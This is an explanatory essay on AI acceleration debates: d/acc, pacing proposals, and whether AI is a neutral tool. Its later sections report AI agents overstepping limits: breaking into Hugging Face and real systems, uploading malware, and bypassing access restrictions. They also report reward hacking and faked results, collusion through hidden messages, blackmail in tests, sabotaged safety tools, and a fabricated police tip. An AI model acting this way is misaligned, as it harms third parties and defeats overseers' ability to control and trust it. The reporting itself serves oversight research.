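Bores lost the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026. With 85% of the votes counted, he had 35% to Micah Lasher's 39%, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026). NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* counted the result as one of Leading the Future's first victories in a competitive election.

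It was a strange victory, because Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and also wanted a moratorium on new data centres. On election night, he told both AI companies that he wouldn't take his cues from either. He had been the favourite and had another $10 million in support from a group backed by Michael Bloomberg, so the $8 million may not have made much difference.

Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety rules, thinks the attacks helped Bores. He told Axios that Bores was polling in single figures before Leading the Future got involved. Calvin has an interest in making Leading the Future look foolish, but Leicht, who wants accelerationists to succeed, had warned before the vote that the attacks were bringing Bores attention and donations.

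Overall, 25 of the 28 candidates the group supported had won their primaries by July 2026, according to a news article on the website of Rep. Lieu's office. But Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that AI super PACs mostly support incumbents, who nearly always win. He thinks much of the spending is meant to warn other politicians against regulating AI without consulting the industry.

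Libertarians generally defend the right to spend money on politics, so the super PAC's spending is consistent with libertarianism. But its stated aim is less libertarian than its reputation. One of its founders, Josh Vlasto, said after Bores's defeat that it would keep supporting candidates who want a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". Leicht doubts that such language means much, and suspects that accelerationists propose frameworks partly so they can claim to favour something.

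### The September backlash

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced that he was resigning from Anthropic in a series of posts on Twitter that got 173 million views. Public concern about AI rose quickly, as did attacks on the people expressing it. President Trump posted that fears of AI "taking over the World" were "a HOAX", and the White House shared a Pentagon account's call for "Americanism, not effective altruism".

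Johnston collected more than 10,000 tweets with keyword searches and sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a doomer cult or linking AI safety to the "woke left". All nine increased sharply after Coxon's resignation. The accounts that pushed them most included Leading the Future, Andreessen's firm, other industry-linked groups and the White House. Johnston concludes that critics who accuse the safety movement of running a paid influence campaign are running something similar.

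The evidence shows that people with money at stake were prominent in the backlash, but not that anyone coordinated it. Johnston searched for accounts that were making these attacks, so his sample can't show how common industry ties were among sceptics in general. He also found busy accounts with no known ties to the industry, including a few on the left who think AI safety fears are industry hype. You would expect a sudden rise in attacks after a widely discussed story, even if nobody had planned it. Johnston accepts that well-funded groups are also promoting the fears.

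### Where accelerationists wanted more government

Accelerationists have also asked the government to do more. Preemption itself requires the federal government to overrule elected state legislatures, and courts would have to enforce Verdon's constitutional right to computing power. Leicht mentions an industrial policy blueprint from OpenAI that proposes sweeping changes to prepare society for rapid AI progress. He notes that some of its ideas, such as transfer payments and shorter working weeks, appeal to populists. The blueprint is hard to call libertarian, though Leicht considers it accelerationist because it aims to create the conditions for maximum speed.

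The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was a clearer test. Anthropic wanted assurances about how the military would use its models, the government refused to accept restrictions, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A libertarian would normally defend a company's right to decide what it sells and on what terms. Leicht says the accelerationists' political operatives instead spent their time fighting on the Pentagon's behalf, but Ball treated the dispute as a warning about a state that wants to control AI. The export controls on Fable and Mythos were an even larger intervention, but Ball couldn't establish which officials were behind them, so it would be unfair to blame accelerationists.

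One of the nine lines of attack Johnston found is that AI regulation is unnecessary because existing liability law lets people who suffer harm sue. That is a respectable libertarian position, but Leicht reports that accelerationists in Illinois supported rules on AI deployment as a way to get shields from liability. Different people may have made these two arguments. If both succeeded, though, AI companies would face neither safety rules nor lawsuits, and accident victims would have to bear their losses themselves.

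## The view that direction matters more than speed

Vitalik Buterin, the Ethereum co-founder, likes technology about as much as Andreessen does. *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023) answered Andreessen's manifesto a month after it came out. Buterin points to a chart of life expectancy on which even the two world wars look small beside a century of improvement, and he thinks a decade of delay does great harm. But he also writes that "not just magnitude but also direction matters", because some technologies make the world better much more reliably than others, and some repair damage that others cause.

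### Three pictures of the road ahead

Buterin compares three pictures of humanity on a road. Opponents of technology see safety behind them and dystopia ahead, so they want to stop or turn back. Accelerationists see danger behind them and utopia ahead, so they want to run. Buterin also sees danger behind, so he thinks standing still is a mistake. But he sees several paths ahead, some good and some bad, so he thinks it is also a mistake to run down whichever is nearest.

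He doesn't expect the pursuit of profit to lead technology in good directions automatically. His examples are mostly environmental. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying it. Solar panels became cheap partly because governments and engineers who worried about the climate worked on them for decades before the panels could compete with coal.

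Clean indoor air has the same problem. Suppose an air filter costs a landlord $10,000 a year and prevents $100 worth of illness for each of the 500 people who use the building. The filter is worth $50,000 a year, but the landlord gets little of that unless tenants notice and pay more rent. This is also an externality, but it benefits people outside the sale instead of harming them.

Buterin's complaint is about the stage when a technology isn't profitable yet and somebody has to pay for it. That doesn't make him an opponent of markets. Once solar panels were cheap, private buyers spread them around the world faster than any ministry could have.

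### Attack and defence

Buterin tells the paths apart by asking whether a technology makes it easier to attack people or to defend them. He counts fraud and disinformation as attacks, as well as bombs. Fewer people die in conflicts where defence is easy, and he thinks people there can also stay free more easily. The Swiss could govern themselves in small, loosely joined cantons partly because mountains made them hard to invade. People on an open plain may need a powerful ruler to survive.

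The historical claim is a bit loose. Afghanistan is also mountainous and hard to conquer, and its people have rarely had free government. But easy defence could still remove one excuse for tyranny, even if it doesn't guarantee democracy.

Buterin lists four kinds of defence:

- Large-scale physical defence protects people from armies and natural disasters. Examples include power and communications networks that keep working after an attack.
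- Small-scale physical defence is mostly protection against disease, such as air filters, vaccines and early detection of new viruses.
- Cyber defence protects computers and data. Buterin includes blockchains and zero-knowledge proofs, which let you prove that you are over 18, for example, without revealing your name or birthday.
- Information defence helps people work out what is true without a central censor. One example is Community Notes on Twitter, which shows a correction only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful.

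Buterin named the programme d/acc. CryptoSlate quotes him as saying that the "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential. These goals can conflict. A government that read everyone's messages might catch more terrorists, but it would be neither decentralised nor very democratic. Buterin's favourite technologies avoid this conflict. An air filter, for example, protects people without surveillance.

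### Bostrom's older version

The word "differential" comes from differential technological development, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in a 2002 paper on existential risks. Bostrom recommended speeding up beneficial technologies, especially protective ones, and slowing dangerous ones. Buterin describes d/acc as a rebranding of that idea with more emphasis on liberal and democratic values.

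Bostrom suspected that if science continues, people will eventually develop every important capability that is possible. Even then, the order matters. Suppose that scientists will invent both a way to make a deadly virus and a vaccine against it by 2040. If the vaccine comes in 2030 and the virus in 2040, people are protected from the start. If the virus comes in 2030 and the vaccine in 2040, people are exposed for ten years and some of them die, even though the world has the same technology in 2040 either way.

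An accelerationist can use this argument too. Bostrom himself considered whether superintelligence should come before other dangerous technologies, because it could help people handle them. If AI will protect us from engineered viruses, we may want it before anyone can engineer one. But this argument for building AI sooner works only if the AI is safe, so it can't justify skipping safety work.

Technologies also lead to one another. Someone who studies viruses to make vaccines may learn how to make more dangerous viruses, so it is hard to speed up only the protective uses of a science.

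### Security proofs for 123 libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its model Claude had written security proofs for 123 open-source software libraries, which are pieces of code that many programs share. This work, which Anthropic did with a company called Theorem, is a good example of defensive acceleration.

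Programmers normally look for flaws by testing, but they can't test everything. A program that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and a computer testing a billion of them per second would need almost 600 years. A proof covers all the inputs by reasoning about the code. A separate program checks every step of the proof, so nobody has to trust Claude. One of Anthropic's results shows that test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a certain size, provided they run one task at a time.

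Such proofs used to take an enormous amount of work. Verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that if AI makes proofs much easier to produce, security might no longer depend on a race to fix the next flaw. Galois works on formal verification, so it would benefit if others accepted this argument, but the reasoning is sound.

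The proofs have limits. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* explains that a proof can't guarantee that the formal statement means what people intended, so people still have to check that. For example, a proof that a bank's software never crashes doesn't show that it never pays the wrong person. Program size is also a problem. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* treats widely used programs of under 200,000 lines as safer candidates for verification and recommends looking for other protections that work on larger ones.

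The skill that produces these proofs also helps attackers. A proof often fails because the code has a flaw, and the failed attempt can show where it is. Claude found bugs in some of the libraries and fixed them before finishing the proofs. A criminal could use a similar model to find the same bugs without reporting them.

Suppose a program has 100 flaws and a model can find 90 of them. If the program's maintainers use the model first and fix all 90, attackers with the same model find nothing. If the attackers use it first, they have 90 flaws to exploit. In practice the maintainers need more than a day's head start, because hospitals and factories can take months to install a fix, and attackers can study the fix to learn what the flaw was.

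AI can also weaken defences that people already rely on, such as encryption, which is one of the technologies d/acc depends on most. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #197* that the US government and eight technology companies urged a rapid switch to new forms of encryption after recent advances in breaking codes. He warns that some future discoveries could be terrifying if the American companies with closed models didn't have a large lead.

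### Is "defensive" a property of the technology?

A few technologies are mostly defensive by nature. An attacker can't do much harm with an air filter or a finished proof. But a tool that finds software flaws can help maintainers fix them or help a thief exploit them, so its effect depends almost entirely on who gets it first.

Defensive technology can also help an attacker. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences, largely because a country that could stop the other side's missiles might feel safe enough to strike first. How defensive a missile shield is therefore depends on the country that owns it as well as on what the shield is built to do.

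Imagining what would happen if the worst people got a technology first is a better test of whether it's defensive than looking at its name. Hardly anyone would need to worry if a terrorist group got air filters first, but a lot of people would if it got the best flaw-finding model first. By this test, general-purpose AI isn't a defensive technology, though it can help people make defensive ones.

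If the order matters, so does the size of a lead. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin explained why a small lead in AI might grow. If every company's AI improves exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between first and second place stays the same, but if that rate itself keeps rising, the ratio grows.

Suppose one company stays three months ahead of its rival. If AI ability doubles every year, the leader is always about 19% more capable. Now suppose instead that the first doubling takes twelve months, the next six, the next three, and so on. After twelve months the leader is still only about 19% more capable, but after 21 months it is twice as capable as its rival, and six weeks later almost three times as capable.

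Giving defenders the best AI early is awkward for d/acc because someone has to decide who the defenders are, and a company might choose large banks over small hospitals. It also keeps the technology in a few hands for a while. Buterin, quoted in Unchained, objects to giving "a small group of people extreme and opaque power" and hoping for the best. Early access for defenders is a mild version of this. Giving up some decentralisation for defence may still be worth it for a few months.

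### What d/acc recommends for AI

Buterin thinks AI needs more caution than other technologies. In most of his examples, one generation of technology causes a problem and people fix it with the next, as they did with the ozone layer. That works only if people survive the problem. He takes the risk of extinction seriously, and he also fears that AI could make surveillance so cheap that nobody could escape a dictator.

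In 2023, Buterin advised building tools that work closely with people. BeInCrypto's *Vitalik Cautions Over AI Totalitarian Future, Offers Alternative Approach* describes this as favouring collaboration between humans and AI over autonomous systems. An architect might sketch a house, let a model fill in the details, change them and try again, so that a person makes decisions at every step. In the longer run, Buterin hopes people can keep up with AI by connecting their brains to computers.

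He doesn't think people can simply keep a superintelligence as a servant. ForkLog reports that he calls that arrangement "an incredibly unstable balance". But the tools he recommends have a similar weakness. If the architect mostly slows the model down, a rival firm will save money by leaving the architect out.

His follow-up of January 2025, *d/acc: one year later*, lists progress on open-source vaccines, indoor air and Community Notes. The bigger change is that he gives more attention to slowing AI down, because good defences might not be ready if superintelligence is only a few years away. According to Coinlive, he proposed two strategies:

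- Legal liability for harm would fall on the people who use AI, the companies that deploy it and the developers who build it. Buterin also suggested making the owners of equipment liable if an AI hijacks it and uses it to cause a catastrophe, which would give every owner a reason to improve security.
- If liability wasn't enough, governments could prepare a "soft pause" that would cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. Large AI chips would need regular permission from several international bodies to keep running. The permission would cover either all the chips or none of them, so nobody could use the system to switch off only a rival.

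Coinlive also reports that one critic called the soft pause naive because it would need military enforcement. Buterin agreed that the task was daunting, but replied that almost every proposal for dealing with very powerful AI is difficult. His reply is fair, but it doesn't show that a soft pause would work.

### The pacing proposals

In September 2026, the head of a leading AI company also asked for a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Even so, he wants companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Training would continue, but companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

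Pacing applies Bostrom's idea within a single technology. Buterin compares vaccines with weapons, while Amodei compares how fast AI gets more capable with how fast people learn to control it.

Amodei gives two reasons for acting now. One is recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI helps build a better one. He says this has made progress drastically faster since about the summer of 2026. The other is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had asked them to. They did little damage, but Amodei fears a similar swarm could take over computers across the whole internet in six to twelve months.

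He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023 because researchers wouldn't have known what to do with the time. Studying the dangers of powerful AI in the models of that period was like learning human psychology from bacteria. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so experiments on them are much more informative. He believes an extra year or two of this research could greatly reduce the risk.

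His plan had three steps: evaluators inside every leading company, coordination among democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian ones. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned part of it into an outline for a law that November. He still opposes a pause, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but he wants to "slow down enough to navigate it safely". As Parekh (2026), in *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, describes it, the law would have five parts:

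1. Companies would assess the risks of a frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, as well as before release.
2. Government agencies or licensed testers would look for dangerous abilities, and the government could block a release or even a training run.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like that of employees.
4. Companies would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
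5. An agency would block models that reached certain levels of ability without matching safety and security.

Amodei also considered limiting computing power but now prefers the fifth rule because it rewards companies for making models safer. States could pass stricter laws, and victims could still sue. This is far from what most accelerationists want, and Parekh calls the second and fifth rules together something close to a licence to train.

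The waiting period is the newest part. Suppose building a model takes 100 days of research, and each new model does research twice as fast as the one before. Without a wait, the next model takes 50 days and the one after that takes 25. If the company has to keep using its older model for the first 14 days each time, those two models take 57 and 32 days. With a 60-day wait, they take 80 and 50. Research still speeds up, but people get more time to study each model before it helps to build its successor.

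*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic adopted 14 days for itself. In the example above, the shorter wait adds only a week to each model. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Parekh (2026) adds in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that the company is moving over 100 more technical staff to safety and security work. These steps cost money, so they are better evidence of sincerity than an essay.

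Twelve days earlier, in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) had complained that when people talk about pacing, "no one knows what that means." He distinguishes pacing from a pause because pacing can also mean going faster when security is good. Amodei's outline addresses part of the complaint, but it is still unclear which abilities would trigger the fifth rule, or how much safety would count as enough.

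### An accelerationist reason to slow down

Pacing might appeal even to people who want AI as soon as possible. Rao (2026) makes this point in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* with the subtitle "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". The phrase adapts a military saying, which means that people who hurry make mistakes and lose more time than they saved.

Self-driving taxis are a good example. In October 2023, one of Cruise's cars dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco, and California suspended the company's permit. Regulators also accused Cruise of withholding information about the accident. Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the taxi service a little over a year later. Waymo, which had expanded more cautiously, later carried passengers in many more cities.

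If rushing brings a technology forward by one year but adds a 20% chance of an accident that leads to a ten-year ban, the expected delay from the ban is two years. That is more than the year gained, so an accelerationist should prefer to go slowly. If the chance is 5%, the expected delay is only half a year, and rushing is worth it.

This argument is good for an industry as a whole but weaker for a single company. If a careless company has an accident, the resulting ban may also apply to its careful rivals. Each company may therefore want the others to slow down while it hurries, which is why Amodei asks for a law.

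### Resilience

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) think both sides pay too much attention to how capable AI is. They sort opinions by whether people take AI's power seriously and whether they take seriously the obstacles to a powerful model changing society. Many AI executives take only the power seriously and expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. Even some of the industry's fiercest critics agree, so they concentrate on slowing the models' development. Others take only the obstacles seriously and want to keep existing institutions as they are.

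Kapoor and colleagues want people to take both rapid AI progress and its slow adoption seriously. In medicine, for example, AI might discover drugs quickly while clinical trials still take years. They ask how to make the trials faster without making them less safe, a question sceptics often don't reach. This is a kind of accelerationism that tries to speed up hospitals and regulators rather than AI models.

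They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's dangers. Resilience means that society can withstand and recover from an attack or accident, whatever caused it. They expect very capable models to remain widely available, so making a few companies' models safe won't be enough. A hospital with paper records and spare generators can keep treating patients after a cyberattack, whether the attacker used Claude, an open model or no AI at all.

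This view is close to d/acc, though its proponents have more faith in institutions and less in cryptography. They accept that slowing AI down "can buy valuable time", but object to people who make the status quo a goal in itself, for example by resisting self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

### Who chooses the direction

All these plans need someone to choose which technologies to favor, and that person may be wrong. European governments encouraged drivers to buy diesel cars because they emit less carbon dioxide, but this made city air dirtier. Hayek's knowledge problem applies here, since no official knows in advance which inventions will be protective.

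Self-interest is a danger too. Buterin made his fortune from a blockchain, and his list of defensive technologies includes blockchains. They may belong there, but criminals also use cryptocurrency to collect ransoms from hacked hospitals.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes this complaint about Amodei. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but thinks all his proposals benefit Anthropic, which was winning the race at the time. Karpf is especially doubtful about evaluators with desks inside the company. Banks have such supervisors because the government requires them and can impose large fines. Karpf expects that an evaluator who earns a fifth of what the Anthropic employees at the next desk earn will eventually apply for a job there. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron.

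Karpf wrote before Part 2 appeared, which calls for a government that can block training. This proposal answers his objection about force better than his objection about self-interest, because a company that helps write the rules can still favour ones it already meets. The 14-day wait is a good reason to have someone outside the company set the number.

The risk of choosing badly is a reason to prefer mild methods where they are enough. A government that wrongly subsidises air filters wastes some money, but patients may die if it wrongly bans a medical model. Funding several kinds of defence at once also leaves room for mistakes. But mild methods may not work on a company that is about to train something dangerous, so this advice suits Buterin's proposals better than Amodei's.

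### If the most capable systems are the danger

People who fear superintelligence have the opposite complaint, that sorting technologies and pacing companies are too weak as measures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei about state laws and liability but objects that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that careful work can make the risks very small. Careful work helps with today's systems but might not help with one much smarter than the people being careful.

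Defences have the same limit, since any list of them covers the attacks people have thought of, and a superintelligence could think of others. For example, a proof that software has no memory errors can stop an AI from breaking in through one, but not from persuading an administrator to give it the password.

In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz adds that nobody has a good plan even for a superintelligence that does what people want. People would face strong pressure to hand it more and more decisions, and he thinks the known alternatives look even worse. He concludes that it would be "kind of insane" to keep trying to build one.

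Defences are still useful despite this objection, because weaker systems can also do a lot of damage and better security would make an attack like the one on Hugging Face harder. But the objection means that someone who expects superintelligence soon can't rely on air filters and proofs alone, as Buterin recognised when he proposed the soft pause.

Amodei's fifth rule, which would block models whose safety hadn't kept up with their abilities, might go further than he intends. If Mowshowitz is right that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe, an honest agency would never approve one, and the law would impose the halt that Amodei opposes.

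## Is an AI system a neutral tool?

A law that blocks unsafe models makes sense only if a model can be unsafe before anyone misuses it. People who call AI a neutral tool tend to doubt that it can be. They think a model is like a kitchen knife, which has no purpose until somebody gives it one.

The comparison fitted the chatbots of 2023 fairly well. Someone asked a question, the program answered, and the person decided what to do with the answer. Companies now also run these models as agents, which are programs that receive a goal, choose a step, carry it out on a computer, and use the result to choose the next step, sometimes for many hours.

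A person slicing bread with a knife makes every cut. But when you ask an AI agent to find out what a rival shop charges for paint, you leave the method to the agent. If the prices are behind a login page, it might report that it can't see them, or it might guess a password.

Machines that act without direct human control aren't new. An autopilot can fly a plane for hours, but it follows rules that engineers wrote for situations such as the plane tilting. What a language model does when it reaches a login page comes mostly from training, so nobody has specified all of it in advance.

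### How a model gets tendencies that nobody wrote down

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, it predicts the next word in an enormous amount of text, and after each guess an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers to make the right word a little more likely. The model picks up grammar and facts this way, but it can also pick up the behaviour of characters in the text. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that a Claude model had threatened people with blackmail in tests, and that Anthropic traced this to internet text that portrays AI as evil and eager to preserve itself. The company says newer models no longer make such threats.

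The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, such as writing a program, and an automatic grader scores each attempt. Training then adjusts the numbers inside the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This works well when the grader rewards what people want, but graders have flaws.

Suppose an honest attempt at a hard programming task passes the grader's tests 20% of the time, while a cheating program that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers always passes. At first the model cheats in 1% of its attempts. Out of 1,000 attempts, 10 cheats and 198 honest programs earn a reward, so cheats make up about 5% of the rewarded attempts. If each new version imitates the rewarded attempts of the one before, the next version will cheat 5% of the time, and later versions will cheat 20%, 56% and then 86% of the time. Real training is messier, but it also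 pushes models towards cheating, even if nobody at the company wants a cheating model and no customer asks for one.

Researchers call this reward hacking, and it can affect behaviour on other tasks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a model that started writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that didn't mention one. Anthropic threw away three days of training to remove this behaviour.

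The company also tested how bad this could get by further training a model on 80 real training tasks that earlier models had cheated on or that reviewers had found easy to cheat on. Researchers then put the model in simulations based partly on that summer's security incidents. It broke out of its simulated enclosure, attacked simulated outside companies and tampered with its own reward. The same model didn't misbehave as much before the extra training, which is good evidence that the flawed tasks caused the change. The experiment is weaker evidence about ordinary products, because the researchers had collected flawed tasks on purpose.

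An earlier Anthropic paper, from November 2025, had a similar result. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, an experimental model hid its intentions and sabotaged safety tools, although nobody had trained or told it to do either.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, which Amodei gave as a reason for pacing, is the largest real example. Two employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated it with OpenAI's permission. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, which include the reasoning agents wrote before acting.

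The agents were taking a test of hacking skill. Each one had to break into a practice program through a particular flaw and retrieve a piece of data as proof. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they found a way to leave messages for each other in a shared system. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, largely about how to fool the scoring program. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scoring worked.

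No user had given the agents this purpose. The instructions allowed only the one flaw, and many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was not allowed. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another justified continuing with "task impossible, peers doing it". METR's search found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

The attack was also pointless. The agents had worked out the right answers within hours and could have passed by handing them in, but they wrongly believed that the scoring program would check how they had found the answers.

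Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run risky experiments for the others. One OpenAI researcher told METR that agents had learned to collaborate in some of their training, which could explain the teamwork. METR didn't investigate how the behaviour arose in training, so this explanation is only a plausible guess. Collaboration is useful in office work, but here it may have made a break-in much bigger.

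A few agents held back, also without any user asking them to. One called the attack malicious and did not take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data, because that counted as manipulating people.

The agents' motives are less certain than their actions. METR couldn't read millions of words of transcripts in six days, so it relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of them. About 5% of the attacking agents ran on the same model, and METR found that the model sometimes described the agents' behaviour too charitably.

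### Claude on the real internet

Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the tests and left it open. In July 2026 the company described the incidents as closer to operational failures, partly because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic said it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. It now also blamed the models' tendencies to interpret evidence in ways that justified carrying on and to keep pursuing the task when this could do harm.

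In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library of Python programs, and 15 systems installed it. Researchers later reran parts of the incident and edited the record to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, responded better to information. It attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

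Anthropic then put several models through a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The models faced the same task, so the difference must have come from the models, which is hard to reconcile with the view that only the user matters.

Misconfiguration doesn't explain every case. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that in nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope and affected real people and organisations.

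Smaller problems turned up in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds:

- Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic flaw in its software.
- It submitted sensitive forms on real websites when it shouldn't have.
- It got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to avoid limits on its own browsing tool.

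Some of these cases involved American government websites. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a tip about a homicide. The model wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area," though it had never been there.

Anthropic says these cases did very little harm. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has nevertheless cut live web access for its internal evaluations. These examples can't show how often such things happen, but they suggest that agents sometimes work around a restriction even when nobody has told them to attack anything.

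### Cheating that spreads between agents

Incidents have many causes, and it is hard to tell which ones mattered. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) changed one thing at a time in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Vaid preregistered the experiments, writing down the design and predictions before collecting the results.

Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests and told the agent to stop and explain if the task was impossible. Working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of what their teammates had submitted. Of these agents, 4% cheated when the record contained only honest work, and 94% cheated when it contained a cheat that the system had accepted.

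In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record went on to cheat.

Cheating sometimes carried over to new problems. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that hadn't seen one. But in a separate experiment with networks of 256 agents, where nobody labelled any work as accepted, cheating spread on the first problem, and then all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second.

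Models behaved very differently under the same rule. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 trials and reported the faulty test every time, while most agents running on several OpenAI models cheated. But Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so this result doesn't show that one company's models are always more honest.

The experiments also show that people can trigger a tendency to cheat without meaning to. When the instructions for an agent working alone mentioned that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 in a group whose instructions lacked that sentence. The instructions still prohibited cheating, so a manager could easily write such a sentence without thinking of it as permission.

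The results are limited because all the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and about four-fifths of the agents ran on a single model. The exact percentages probably won't apply to accounting or customer service.

### The case for still calling it a tool

People made important decisions at every stage of these incidents. OpenAI trained the agents, gave many of them impossible tasks and switched off the filters that block hacking. It also had a warning, because agents had gained administrator access to the shared system on 26 June and overloaded it on 4 July. OpenAI investigated, fixed the flaw, wiped the messages and restarted its tests on 7 July, but the agents were leaving messages again the next day. Anthropic believes its four incidents wouldn't have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended.

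A defender of neutrality can rightly say that the fault still lies with people, but it often lies with the company that made the model rather than with the user. If a shopkeeper sends an agent to find paint prices and it guesses a password, the shopkeeper didn't choose that method and may never hear about it. The developer, whose training rewarded getting past obstacles, had far more influence over what the agent did.

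*AI as Normal Technology*, the best-known argument for treating AI as a tool, accepts much of this. The essay, which Narayanan and Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, describes AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They think this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades and more and more of people's work to consist of controlling it. They also warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

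Their essay is about whether people can control AI, which is a separate question from whether AI is neutral. A car that pulls to the left isn't neutral, but a mechanic can fix it and a driver can correct for it. On this view, the failures of 2026 are problems for engineers and managers, who should check that a task is possible before setting it, isolate dangerous tests, watch what agents do and repair bad training tasks.

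Decent evidence suggests that such measures help. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in its incidents, and that the filters on its public model Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied most closely. In Vaid's experiments, a single warning from an honest agent cut cheating sharply, at least when the warning came before the system had accepted a cheat.

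Some of the faults are unusual for engineering, though, because they can corrupt the evidence used to detect them. Anthropic also tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event, and it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as a simulation. In the Hugging Face case, about 7% of the transcripts contained faked results that agents had inserted into their own records. METR saw only small trials of this. Ordinary engineering may still be enough, but it will need checks that don't depend on the model's own account.

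### A tendency is not a conscience

"AI is not neutral" can mean that a model has built-in tendencies, or that it is a moral agent, someone who can understand right and wrong and deserve blame. For example, a guard dog may have a strong tendency to bite postmen, which its trainer gave it and its new owner knows nothing about, but people don't consider the dog a moral agent.

The 2026 evidence shows that models, like the dog, have tendencies. Different models behave differently under the same instructions, and training can change their behavior. None of the experiments tested whether a model understands why hacking is wrong or could deserve punishment for it.

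Some of the agents at Hugging Face wrote that the attack might be unethical, but that isn't enough to show they were guilty. Models learn from human writing, in which people often worry about ethics, so a model might write such a sentence without understanding it. Anthropic's retreat in September is a good reason not to take a model's statements about itself at face value.

This distinction leaves Pitt's argument partly intact. He said that values belong to people, and he could accept all these results and still say that a tendency to cheat is no more a value than a dog's tendency to bite. But his advice never to blame the machine is less useful when the machine's tendencies need fixing. Someone who doesn't blame the machine can still want to know its tendencies before using it where it could do harm.

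### What this means for speed

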